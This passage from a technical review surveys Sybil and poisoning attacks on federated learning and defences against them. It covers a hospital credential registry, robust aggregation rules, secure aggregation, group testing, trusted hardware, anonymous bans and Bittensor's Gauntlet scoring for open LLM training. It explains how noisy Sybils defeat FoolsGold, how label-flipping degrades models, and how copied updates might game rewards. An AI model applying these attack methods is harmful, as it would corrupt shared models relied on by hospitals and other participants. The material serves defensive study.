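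Without an attack, the shared model reached an AUC of 0.869 after 100 rounds. A model trained on all the data in one place reached 0.876, and models that hospitals trained alone averaged 0.852.

The attack runs lasted 50 rounds. From round 10, 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined the ten hospitals, which made them 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the participants. They used three strategies:

- Identical Sybils all sent the same random vector in place of a trained model.
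- Varied Sybils sent a common random vector to which each had added its own noise.
- Label-flipping Sybils trained properly, but on 5,000 real records with the outcomes reversed.

Each Sybil claimed as much data as an average hospital. The trimmed mean and Krum need an estimate of the number of malicious clients, and Tertulino and colleagues set it as close to the true number as each rule allows. A real server would not know the true number, so the test gave both rules an advantage.

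### When half the participants are Sybils

With plain averaging and no gate, two identical Sybils lowered the AUC to 0.826 and five lowered it to 0.568. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum performed as well as they did without an attack while the Sybils were in the minority, but all three failed when identical Sybils made up 50% or 60% of the participants. The table gives the AUC with ten Sybils among 20 participants. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise relative to that of the common vector.

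| Defence | Identical | Varied, noise 0.1 | Varied, noise 1 | Label-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | Below 0.5 | Not tested | 0.790 | 0.191 |
| Krum | Below 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | Failed | 0.892 |
| Gate with plain averaging | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The gate rejects Sybils before their updates reach the server, so its result for identical Sybils also applies to varied ones. An AUC of 0.113 is worse than guessing because the model has learned the reversed outcomes. In 89% of pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, it ranks the survivor as more at risk.

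A small amount of noise was enough to change Krum's choice from a Sybil update to an honest one. With 20 updates and f set to 8, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its ten nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the lowest total. An identical Sybil has nine copies at a distance of zero and one honest neighbour far away, while an honest update has nine honest neighbours close by and one Sybil far away. The two long distances are about equal, so the Sybil has the lower total because its copies add nothing. With noise of 0.1, the squared distance between two Sybils rises from 0 to about 2 × 0.1² × 4,225 ≈ 85. This was evidently more than the squared distance between honest updates, because Krum then chose an honest one.

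The study also tested norm clipping, which shortens any update longer than the round's median to that median. The random vectors were much longer than honest updates, so clipping worked against ten identical Sybils (AUC 0.880), but it failed against 15 (0.435), when the median length was that of a Sybil. Clipping did not help against label-flipping Sybils, whose updates had ordinary lengths (0.202 with ten Sybils).

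With the gate and plain averaging, the AUC was 0.874 without an attack and 0.873 at every share of identical Sybils up to 60%. With the gate and the median, it was 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils. The higher AUC is due to the median, not the gate. In two of the five random divisions of the data, plain averaging made the model slowly worse after the first ten rounds, and the median reduced this drift.

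Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that the gate was certain to succeed. None of the Sybils had a credential, and the simulation did not include an attacker trying to obtain one. During training, the contract rejected all 385 of the Sybils' attempts to authorize themselves and all 15,785 hashes they sent. The runs confirm that the software does what the proof requires, but they can't show how often a real issuer would approve a fake hospital. The failures of the other defences are more informative, since those defences might have worked.

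### How varied Sybils defeated FoolsGold

FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose accumulated updates resemble each other. This worked perfectly against identical Sybils, whose updates had a cosine similarity of 1. It also worked against label-flipping Sybils, whose updates were similar because they had the same goal and starting point. These Sybils never had more than 4% of the total weight.

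Noise lowers the similarity between two Sybils' updates to about 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the noise level. The similarity is 0.99 at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.92 at 0.3, and FoolsGold still worked at both levels. At a noise level of 1, the similarity is only 0.5. The honest hospitals' updates were more similar than that because the hospitals were all learning to predict the same outcome from the same variables, so FoolsGold reduced their weight and kept the Sybils'. With five Sybils, a third of the participants, the AUC fell to 0.464. The Sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, probably because the hospitals were all trying to repair the same damage, which made their updates even more alike.

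The long record did not help, apparently because each Sybil kept the same noise vector throughout. Each Sybil's accumulated updates therefore stayed as different from the others' as they had been in the first round.

Fung and colleagues, who designed FoolsGold, had expected noise to weaken the attack, because less similar updates are also less focused on the attacker's goal. That holds for an attacker who wants the model to read 1s as 7s. The Sybils in the hospital study only had to ruin the model, and a random vector does that with or without extra noise.

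Fung and colleagues had also tested a noise attack, in which two Sybils added opposite noise vectors to their updates. The noise cancelled out in the sum but made the updates look different. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters and failed when it compared only the most influential tenth or fewer. The version of FoolsGold in the hospital study compared all parameters equally, so it lacked this protection. The protection might not have been enough, because it works best against noise in parameters that hardly matter, such as those for the black edges of digit images, and the varied Sybils added noise to every parameter.

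All the records came from one hospital system, which presumably treats patients and records diagnoses in much the same way throughout. Records from independent hospitals would differ more, so FoolsGold might have done better on them, but the median and Krum would have been less reliable.

### Approved hospitals that poison the model

Another set of runs had no Sybils. Instead, starting in round 10, the largest one or two of the ten approved hospitals reversed the outcomes in their own training data. The gate admitted their updates because their credentials were valid.

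| Combining rule behind the gate | AUC with one malicious hospital | AUC with two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Median | 0.894 | 0.893 |

Each figure for plain averaging is the mean of three very different runs. The AUCs were 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480 with one malicious hospital, and 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204 with two. Plain averaging gives large hospitals more weight, and the largest one held about 19% of all admissions in one of the divisions. The median weights all ten hospitals equally, and at least eight of them were honest.

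This is the best argument for using both defences together. The gate reduces the number of malicious participants, and the median limits the harm from those that remain. However, the test covered at most two insiders with a crude attack. Tertulino and colleagues did not test hospitals that conspire, plant a backdoor or exaggerate the amount of data they hold. Exaggeration would increase a hospital's weight in plain averaging but would not help it with the median.

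A patient insider could also send small biases that don't look unusual in any single round. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem on one-round rules applies to the median with or without a gate. The gate could provide the advance registration they suggested alongside worker momentum, but the hospital study did not test momentum.

### Revocation and readmission

Suppose the issuer signs a credential for a hospital on day 1, valid until day 365, and later learns that the hospital is poisoning the model. The contract then works like this:

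1. On day 40, the issuer revokes the credential. The contract marks the address as revoked and will now accept only credentials issued after day 40. It rejects the hospital's next hash, even though the credential has not expired.
2. On day 41, the hospital sends its old credential to the contract again. The signature is still genuine and the expiry date is still in the future, but the issue date is too early, so the contract rejects it. Without this check, anyone could undo the revocation, because old credentials are public on the blockchain.
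3. On day 60, the issuer decides to readmit the hospital and signs a new credential. Its issue date is after day 40, so the contract accepts it and removes the mark.

A revocation takes effect immediately, even in the middle of a round, but an update that the contract has already admitted stays in that round's average. Tertulino and colleagues tried each forbidden step once, and the contract rejected them all. It also accepted the hospital again once the hospital had a newer credential. They didn't run any training in which a hospital poisoned the model, lost its credential and tried to return, so they tested only the contract's rules and not a whole defence.

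W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* describes a standard way to revoke credentials without such a contract. The issuer publishes a long string of zeros and ones in which each credential has its own position, and verifiers check the value at that position.

The important difference between the hospital design and the reconnection simulation by Szeląg and colleagues is who approves a new identity. In the simulation, the server sent a key to a client that had only announced an identity. In the hospital design, an expelled hospital can still create a new address, but the issuer must sign a credential for it. The contract cannot link the two addresses to the same hospital, so if the issuer keeps no record of which institution received which credential, the hospital can return with a clean history.

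Readmission also makes mistaken expulsions less harmful. A hospital that the issuer wrongly revoked can present its case and return under its own name, whereas an attacker would have to persuade the issuer to use this route. Hospitals hold their own keys, so neither the issuer nor the server can frame one by sending a hash in its name. If the server kept the suspicious update, others can check whether it matches the hash the hospital sent. They would still have to judge whether the update was malicious or came from unusual patients.

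A hospital's credential can be revoked only after someone notices the poisoning, and the study doesn't specify how that would happen. The contract doesn't examine updates, and the median limits a malicious hospital's influence but doesn't identify the hospital. A hospital could therefore keep sending poisoned updates for the whole run without losing its credential.

### How many mistakes an issuer can make

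With ten honest hospitals, the gate followed by the median can withstand at most nine fake ones, and the gate followed by Krum at most seven. If the issuer wrongly approved 1% of fake applications, 1,000 fake applications would yield ten credentials on average. The issuer can prevent this by making applications expensive or by checking them against an official register. A register works for hospitals because there are few of them and the state licenses them, but phones and anonymous volunteers have no such register.

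An issuer that makes no mistakes may still approve several participants with the same owner. For example, if a company owns 12 licensed hospitals and each has its own credential, its hospitals outnumber ten independent ones. Whether this is a Sybil attack depends on whether the federation wants to count hospitals or owners, and the issuer has to apply that choice.

A corrupt issuer, or anyone who steals the issuer's secret key, can admit any number of Sybils and revoke every honest hospital. The blockchain would record each step where the other members could see it, but the contract would still carry it out.

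### Fees and delays

Recording one hash took 46,873 gas, so a round with ten hospitals took 468,730. Tertulino and colleagues assumed a gas price of 20 gwei and an ether price of $3,000, which makes a round on Ethereum cost

468,730 × 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3,000 ≈ $28

and 100 rounds about $2,800. On Arbitrum, the same round would cost about $0.14, not counting a fee for storing data on Ethereum. Arbitrum is a rollup, a network that processes transactions itself and regularly records the results on Ethereum. Authorizing a hospital with a signed credential would cost about $4.80 on Ethereum at the same prices, and revoking it about $3.20.

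The $28 figure depends mostly on the assumed gas price. Liang and colleagues used a price of 0.075 gwei for February 2026. At that price, with ether still at $3,000, a round on Ethereum would cost about 11 cents. The Glamsterdam upgrade, which an Ethereum test network has used since October 2026, raised the gas for recording a hash by a third. If the main network adopted the same charges, the $28 would rise to $37.

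The delay was small on the researchers' own computer, where recording a hash took 0.05 seconds and a hospital's training took about 5 seconds per round. Confirmation typically took 1.2 seconds on Arbitrum's public test network and 10.6 seconds on Ethereum's. Hospitals using Ethereum would therefore have to start training for the next round before the blockchain had confirmed the previous one.

The gate makes Sybils useless, but rejected attempts cost the attacker nothing, because the software predicts that the contract will reject them and never adds them to a block. An attacker could still flood the network's computers with requests.

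### Ordinary certificates would also exclude Sybils

The same issuer could sign ordinary digital certificates, like those that identify secure websites, and the server could accept connections only from hospitals that have one. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this would exclude Sybils just as well, at negligible cost and with a delay of milliseconds. The gate's AUC would have been the same, since the AUC depends only on which updates the server admits.

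The blockchain changes who enforces admission and who can check it. With certificates, the server's operator decides which updates to accept, and the only record is in the operator's logs. With the registry, every node applies the admission rule, and all members can see who received a credential, who lost it and who sent which hash. Several servers can also share one registry, and a new server can take over from one that has failed.

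These records don't show whether the server followed the rule. A dishonest server could add an update that the contract had never admitted, and nobody could tell from the blockchain, which holds only hashes. The proof's fourth assumption is that the server doesn't do this. Members could drop that assumption only if the server proved cryptographically that it had combined the right updates, or combined them inside hardware that its operator cannot tamper with.

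Tertulino and colleagues recommend certificates where the members accept one trusted operator, as they did in every deployment that Kuo, Yadav and Smith's interviewees described. Acheme and Edegbe (2026), in *A Decentralized Identity Framework for Secure Federated Learning in Healthcare*, also object that earlier trust frameworks often rely on blockchains that need a lot of computing resources. A blockchain registry is worth using mainly for hospitals that can agree on an issuer but do not want any single member or company to control the list of participants.

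## Protocols that hide clients' updates or names, and what can still be traced

The hospital registry keeps a permanent record of who sent which hash, and its server sees every update in full. Many other systems hide the updates from the server, the clients' names, or both, because an update can reveal something about the data it was computed from. Hiding either one removes information that the server could use to recognise a malicious client.

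### How masks hide a single update

Secure aggregation relies on random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 40, and C is malicious. Each pair secretly agrees on a mask, which one of the two adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 70. The clients then send:

- A: 2 + 50 + 20 = 72
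- B: 3 − 50 + 70 = 23
- C: 40 − 20 − 70 = −50

The three messages add up to 45, the true sum of the updates, so the average is 15. The server may notice that 15 is far too high, but it can't tell which client caused this. If the masks had been 12, 20 and 32, the same messages would have come from updates of 40, 3 and 2, and A would be the attacker. Real systems draw masks at random from such a large range that all these explanations are equally likely.

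The server therefore can't compute a median, a Krum distance, a FoolsGold similarity or any other score that needs individual updates. It can still see which clients took part, because the masks hide only the contents of their updates.

A client that drops out can leave behind masks that don't cancel. If C loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the messages from A and B add up to 95 instead of 5. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the four-step version of the protocol that Google built for phones. The phones set up shared secrets in the first two steps and upload masked updates in the third. In the fourth, the remaining phones reveal enough secrets for the server to remove any leftover masks.

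Some of the protocol's work grows with the square of the number of clients, since 100 clients form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. In 2019 this limited the protocol to a few hundred phones, so Google's server split the phones into groups, ran the protocol on each group, and then added the group sums without masks. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newer algorithm handles thousands of clients per round.

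The privacy of secure aggregation depends on who the clients are. If the server secretly controls B and C, it knows the masks they share with A and can calculate A's update as 72 − 50 − 20 = 2. Daly and colleagues describe this Sybil attack by the service provider as an open problem. Honest clients, like the server, therefore need evidence that the other participants are real.

### Phones without names

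In the system Bonawitz and colleagues described, phones took part anonymously, without a user account. The server stored nothing permanently until it had combined a whole round of updates, so that nobody could steal a log of individual updates. A phone that poisoned round 10 therefore left no record for the server to check in round 20.

In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues likewise assumed that phones carry no state between rounds. They gave typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and at least a million devices overall. With a million devices, 500 per round and 1,000 rounds, a device takes part 0.5 times on average, so most devices would never build up a record.

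Instead of identifying users, Google relied on attestation, in which a phone gives the server evidence that it is a genuine device running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues expected this to give some protection against compromised phones, but they did not address people who steer a model with many uncompromised phones.

Such a phone farm would supply only a small share of the updates in a large population. If the server in the Japanese keyboard run had drawn evenly from the 35.5 million available devices, 101 phones would have supplied about 55 of the 19.5 million updates. That small share protects the model only if the system also limits the size of each update.

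Play Integrity has replaced SafetyNet as Android's attestation service (MacDonald and Herwig, *AttestLens*, 2026). By default, it identifies the app and reports whether Google Play installed it and whether the device is Android-certified (Google, *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*). *Project Florida* (2023), a federated learning platform, requires a valid verdict from Google's service or a similar one from Huawei before a phone can join a task.

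These default signals describe the kind of device that is connecting but don't identify the individual device, so an expelled phone that is still genuine would pass the same check again. The check can also miss tampering. Apple warns that App Attest, its equivalent service, can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system.

### Marks that survive a reset

Both companies also let an app's developer store a few bits of data about a device. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes three bits per device, stored on Google's servers, whose meaning the developer chooses. The developer can read these bits but gets no device or user identifier. Google (2025) states that the bits remain after someone reinstalls the app or resets the device. Apple stores two bits per device and, according to its video for developers, a timestamp.

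A federated learning server could set one of these bits when it expels a phone, then recognise the phone after a reset without learning who owns it. It could also keep a crude reputation score by counting failed checks, up to three with two bits or seven with three. The companies' own examples are abuses such as claiming a free trial twice or creating fake accounts, not poisoned updates.

The mark belongs to the device, so an attacker can escape it by buying another phone. The cost C of a new identity in the earlier inequality is then the price of a phone, which is much more than the cost of a blockchain address, but a determined attacker could pay it. An honest person who buys the expelled phone second-hand might inherit the ban. Under secure aggregation, the server wouldn't know which phone to mark.

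### Testing groups instead of single clients

A server can find a malicious client without seeing its update by testing sums over overlapping groups. Suppose nine clients form a 3 × 3 grid, and the server sees only the sum for each row and each column. If the sums for row 2 and column 3 look poisoned and the other four look clean, the malicious client is the one in both groups. If there are two malicious clients in different rows and columns, four clients come under suspicion, and two of them are honest.

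Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, developed this idea for small federations of organisations. With 15 clients, it works as follows:

1. The server assigns the clients to eight overlapping groups of four, and each group runs secure aggregation separately.
2. The server tests each group's combined model on 100 labelled examples of its own. It clusters the groups by their test results and model parameters, and treats the best-performing cluster as clean.
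3. From the eight results, it calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, assuming that each test is wrong 5% of the time.
4. It removes the suspects, and the remaining clients continue with ordinary secure aggregation.

Overlapping groups can leak information. If one group contained A, B and C and another only A and B, subtracting the second group's sum from the first's would reveal C's update. *FedGT* uses error-correcting codes to choose groups so that no combination of sums isolates fewer than four clients. Each client is therefore hidden among four instead of 15. The test round takes about twice the usual communication.

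In the experiments, malicious clients relabelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, or melanomas as harmless moles in a set of skin images. The table gives results with five malicious clients out of 15. RFA is an earlier robust method that works with secure aggregation but doesn't identify malicious clients. The first version of *FedGT* removes as many clients as the server estimates to be malicious, and the second removes every client whose level of suspicion is above a threshold. Accuracy on the skin images is the average over the classes.

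| Defence | Horses classified as deer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Melanomas classified as moles | Skin image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| RFA | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| Removing exactly the attackers | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

The threshold version nearly stopped the attack on CIFAR-10, but it also removed honest clients, which left accuracy lower than with no defence. On the skin images, it reduced the targeted error more than removing exactly the attackers did. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that some honest clients had such unusual data that they also biased the model. Removing them helped reduce the targeted error, but overall accuracy fell to 54.9%.

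The server ran the test only once, in the first or fifth round. An attacker that behaved well in that round could poison every later round, and so could an expelled client that rejoined afterwards under a new name. The server would have to repeat the test to catch either one.

### Scores from the results of whole rounds

In systems that draw a random sample of clients each round, the sample itself is a test group. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, showed that a server can score clients just by watching how much the shared model improves. Their method, QI, has three rules:

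- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point.
- If a round improves the model less than the next round does, everyone in it loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

Suppose clients A and B raise accuracy by 4 percentage points in round 1, C and D lower it by 1 in round 2, and A and E raise it by 3 in round 3. C and D each lose a point for the decline and another because round 3 had a better result. A and E each gain a point, so the final scores are 1 for A and E, 0 for B, and −2 for C and D. The server can't tell whether C or D is to blame until they train with different partners.

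Pejó and colleagues tested a client that reversed its updates. After 100 rounds with five clients, two of which took part in each round, its score was 23 to 27 points below the honest average. With 100 clients and ten per round, the gap was 1.4 to 5.0 points, because clients took part in ten rounds on average and shared each round with nine others. Clients that sent empty updates to avoid work were harder to find. In one setting with 25 clients, such a client scored no lower than the honest ones.

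Clients can also gain under QI by changing their names. Two of the three rules only subtract points, so honest clients ended the five-client runs with average scores of about −3 to −5. If newcomers start at 0, a client that re-registers ranks above the average honest client with a long record. A server would need to compare clients by points per round or give newcomers a lower starting score.

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines the two methods. The server forms *FedGT*'s groups in almost every round, applies QI's rules to comparisons between groups, and adds up the scores. The table gives F1 scores for finding five malicious clients among 15 after 20 rounds, where the attackers shifted every label by one. Cosine similarity is included as a baseline without privacy, because it requires each client's individual update.

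| Method | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGT, one round | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| QI, one round | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| FedGT, many rounds | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| QI, many rounds | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

Keeping a record over many rounds clearly helped, and with uneven data the private scores beat cosine similarity. But repeated grouping may weaken privacy. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes between rounds, so the server can combine sums from different rounds. Suppose clients A, B, C and D have stable values of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and over four rounds the server sees the sum of every group of three: 9, 10, 11 and 12. Adding these and dividing by 3 gives the total for all four clients, 14. Subtracting 12, the sum of the group without A, gives A's value of 2. Xhemrishi and colleagues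 leave open how to design groups that prevent this.

A client that leaves can keep its QI score if it returns under its old name, but it starts again if it takes a new one. QI also stops working if the server doesn't know which clients took part in each round. Pejó and colleagues recommend hiding this information to protect clients, because they regard QI as a privacy leak, although a useful one.

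### Scoring inside protected hardware

A processor can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the computer's operator can't read. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program runs there. If clients encrypt their updates for such a program, it can inspect each one and release only the combined model.

Akram, Gritti and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning*, ran Krum, the trimmed mean and the median this way on Secret Network, a public blockchain whose nodes execute smart contracts inside protected areas of Intel processors. With 15 clients, five of them malicious, and a digit classifier of 79,510 parameters, combining the updates took 2.6 to 3.5 seconds. SABLE, an earlier system that computes a trimmed mean on data that stays encrypted, took 1,040 seconds. On Secret Network, each client also needed about four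 seconds to upload its update.

Fees limit the system more than computing time does. The contract stores updates until it has enough, and each update costs more than the one before. If the first costs x, the fifteenth costs 15x, and all 15 together cost 120x. The network rejects transactions whose fees grow too high, so the system may not work for larger models or federations.

The choice of aggregation rule also affects privacy. Krum outputs one client's complete update, and anyone on the network can request the new model, so the hardware hides whose update Krum selected but not the update itself. The trimmed mean reveals less because it usually averages values from several clients.

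Akram and colleagues don't keep reputation scores, though their contract could, since it can link each update to its sender. The contract's owner decides which clients may take part and can revoke their permission. As in the registry systems, a client expelled under one address would have to persuade the owner to admit it under another.

Google's newer design for phones, which trains on encrypted uploads, also uses such hardware. *Federated Learning in Practice* explains that each upload comes with a policy listing the permitted programs, and a service inside the hardware gives decryption keys only to those programs. The policy could permit a program that scores phones privately, but the published examples concern privacy rules for the output. Scoring would also need an identifier that links a phone's uploads over time.

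All of this depends on the hardware maker being trustworthy and the hardware having no flaws. In 2022, security researchers used a flaw in Intel processors to extract the key that protected all private transactions on Secret Network. In a system like Akram and colleagues', an attacker with that key could have read every client's updates.

### Proofs that an update is well formed

A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show a verifier that a statement about its masked update is true without revealing anything else. In federated learning, the statement is usually that the update's length is below a limit.

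Suppose 1,000 honest clients and one attacker send updates, and the limit on an update's length is 1. Without the limit, the attacker could send an update of length 5,000 and move the average by about 5. The limit reduces that to at most 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Each proof is tied to one client's message, so the server knows which client sent an invalid one. Others can check the proof too, which makes a failed proof much better grounds for taking a client's stake than a low score from a detector.

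Proofs that an update is within a limit don't expose an attacker that stays within it, as A Little Is Enough does and a carefully made backdoor can. Akram and colleagues mention two single-server systems that use such proofs, RoFL and ACORN. They consider the proofs too resource-intensive for practical use, though they did not measure this.

The limit on update length works equally well after a client leaves and returns, because it applies to every update regardless of the sender's history. It doesn't stop Sybils, since 1,000 fake clients that each send an update of length 1 have as much influence as 1,000 honest ones.

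### A ban without a name

Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide who a client is. In *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), a certificate authority signs each sensor device's public key. The device proves to a smart contract that it has a valid certificate without showing the certificate or the key, and the contract registers a handle for it. Other participants learn that the device is approved but not which device it is.

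Such a proof doesn't by itself prevent a second registration. If an expelled device could choose another handle and repeat the proof, it would rejoin without its bad record, so the handle has to depend on something the device can't change.

Anonymous credentials can achieve this. The issuer checks that a person has no credential yet and signs a secret number s without seeing it. Each project publishes a number h, and a client joins with the tag hˢ and a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed the same s. Suppose s = 5 in the toy arithmetic from the identification scheme, which keeps only remainders after division by 23. In a project with h = 3, the client's tag is 13, the remainder of 3⁵ = 243. If the client leaves and returns, its tag is 13 again, so a ban or a reputation score still applies. In another project with h = 4, its tag is 12. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can tell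 that the two tags belong to the same client.

This is a modern form of the one-per-arena certificates that Friedman and Resnick proposed. It lets a project recognise a returning client without knowing its name, but the project can link everything the client does there.

BLAC, a scheme that Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith published in 2007, also removes this link. The client uses a fresh base b for each session and leaves a ticket containing b and bˢ. To ban the client, the server puts the ticket on a public list. Everyone who connects later must prove that their secret did not produce any ticket on the list. With b = 2, the client above leaves 2⁵ = 32, which reduces to 9, and after the ban it can no longer prove that its secret gives a different result. A client with s = 7 gets 13 and passes. Each connection requires one such comparison for every ticket on the list, so 1,000 comparisons after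 1,000 bans.

BLAC supports bans but not reputation scores, because its fresh tickets hide which client took part in which rounds, and QI requires that information. A project tag that stays the same supports both. With either method, secure aggregation can still prevent the server from knowing which ticket or tag to ban.

Both methods work against a returning client only if the issuer gives each person one credential. If someone can report a lost phone and receive a credential for a new secret, the old ban no longer applies to them. The issuer can prevent this by reissuing the same secret from a protected backup. It can also ban the old credential and carry its record over to the new one, but then someone has to link the two credentials.

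### Permanent ledgers and the right to erasure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases demand that an organisation delete data about them. A reputation score attached to a person's blockchain address can fall under this law even if the ledger contains no name, because someone may be able to link the address to that person. Pejó and colleagues raised the same question about the scores that QI infers. The GDPR generally doesn't cover data about a company or hospital, so the conflict mainly concerns phones and individual volunteers.

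In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published guidelines on blockchains for consultation. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to respect people's rights, so designers have to plan for deletion before they store anything.

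A common solution is to keep the scores in an ordinary database and put only a hash on the blockchain. If the hash covers only a known address and a score between 0 and 1 with two decimals, anyone can recover the score by trying 101 possibilities. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this. If the operator later deletes the score and the random number, the hash stays on the ledger, but nobody can work out what it referred to.

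Deletion also removes the evidence against an expelled client. The right to erasure has exceptions, and an operator with a strong enough reason may keep some data despite an objection. A private list of bans that expire after a year would probably be easier to justify than a permanent public table of everyone's scores. But if the operator has to delete the whole record, the client can rejoin under its own name with the newcomer score.

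## Evidence from open training runs on a blockchain

Since 2025, strangers have trained a few language models together over the internet, joining and leaving when they like and earning cryptocurrency for useful updates. This is not strictly federated learning, because they train on public text instead of private data. But the rounds work in much the same way, and the system must still assess how far to trust updates from unknown participants. Unlike simulated attackers, these participants choose their own methods and keep what they earn.

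The runs described here took place on Bittensor, a blockchain whose currency is TAO. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task. On a training subnet, peers (Bittensor calls them miners) send updates, validators score them, and the blockchain pays both. Each peer is identified by its hotkey, a cryptographic key that occupies one of the subnet's numbered slots. Anyone can generate a hotkey, and nobody checks who owns it.

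### How Gauntlet scores a peer

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the scoring system they built for a run that anyone could join. A round goes as follows:

1. Each peer trains on a portion of the public dataset that the system assigns to it, plus any other data it likes. It uploads its update to cloud storage within a short time window.
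2. A validator picks five peers at random. For each one, it measures the model's loss (its error in predicting text) on a random batch of data, applies a scaled-down version of the peer's update, and measures the loss again. The drop is the peer's loss score.
3. The validator ranks the five peers by loss score and adjusts their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The ratings carry over from round to round.
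4. It repeats the loss test on the data assigned to each peer. If the loss falls more on the assigned data than on the random batch, the result is +1, otherwise −1. The validator mixes this result into a running average, μ, which starts at 0.
5. It runs quick checks on a larger group, which always includes the current top 15 peers. A peer fails if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model is more than about three steps out of date. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75.
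6. A peer's score is μ times its OpenSkill rating. The 15 peers with the highest scores each get a weight of 1/15 in the combined update, and all others get none.

The ratings use ranks because loss scores vary a lot between rounds. If three updates lower the loss by 0.010, 0.008 and 0.002 in one round and by 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001 in the next, the scores fall by half or more but the order stays the same. A peer doesn't need to be tested in every round, since it keeps its rating until its next test.

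Step 4 is meant to catch peers that copy someone else's update. An honest peer's update should work best on the data that peer was assigned. If it does in 80% of tests, μ settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update has no advantage on the copier's assigned data, so +1 and −1 are about equally likely, and both μ and the peer's score stay near 0. Like the repeated calculations in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, this check requires public data.

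Under the penalty in step 5, four failures in a row reduce a μ of 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.19. The current top 15 face these checks every time, while only five peers per round take the loss test, so a peer that goes offline loses its place much faster than it could earn it back.

### One strong peer or ten weak ones

A validator subtracts the lowest score in the group from each peer's score, then pays peers in proportion to the square of the result. If the lowest score is 0, a peer that scores 10 gets 100 shares, while ten peers that score 1 each get 10 shares in total. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs) would combine them into one strong peer instead of registering ten weak ones.

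The rule works only if splitting hardware among identities lowers their scores enough. Ten identities earn more than one scoring 10 if each scores above 10/√10 ≈ 3.2. If one party could submit ten copies of the same good update and each scored 10, it would get 1,000 shares and hold ten of the 15 places in the combined update. Squaring the scores makes this fraud more profitable, so preventing it depends on the data check.

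That check may be weak because it records whether an update does better on its assigned data but not by how much. Someone with ten identities could train a single update on all ten assigned portions and submit it under every name. Its advantage on each portion would be small but might be enough to pass. The attacker would still have to process all ten portions but might avoid training ten competitive updates. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a peer that used twice the usual amount of data gained a higher rating, and a peer that fell three rounds behind lost rating. The simulations did not include copying or duplicate identities.

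When the check works, it has the same effect as Douceur's simultaneous puzzles, except that the work is useful. Someone with ten times the hardware needed for one identity can still hold ten identities.

### The first open run

The first run with Gauntlet trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Peers needed no approval to join, and the blockchain paid them throughout. On three standard tests of common sense and elementary science, the model scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2%. A model that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of steps scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9%.

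The open run learned faster than the conventional one in its first half. Lidin and colleagues suggest that peers were trying to earn more by processing more than the default 400,000 tokens (pieces of words) per round or by improving their settings. Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, warns that peers on this subnet lose their slots if they run only the default code. The incentives evidently made participants compete. However, the conventional run used about 120 billion tokens and the open one between 100 and 200 billion, so the open run may have needed more data for the same result.

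### Covenant-72B

The same group, by then called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet again for a much larger model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report that peers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, trained for 20 minutes per round, then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds. The run took about 6,200 rounds, or roughly three months at that pace.

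Peers could join and leave freely. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model, with a maximum of 20. About 7.5 updates per round therefore went unused. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks and low quality as reasons, but don't report how many were faulty, how many were copies and how many were malicious.

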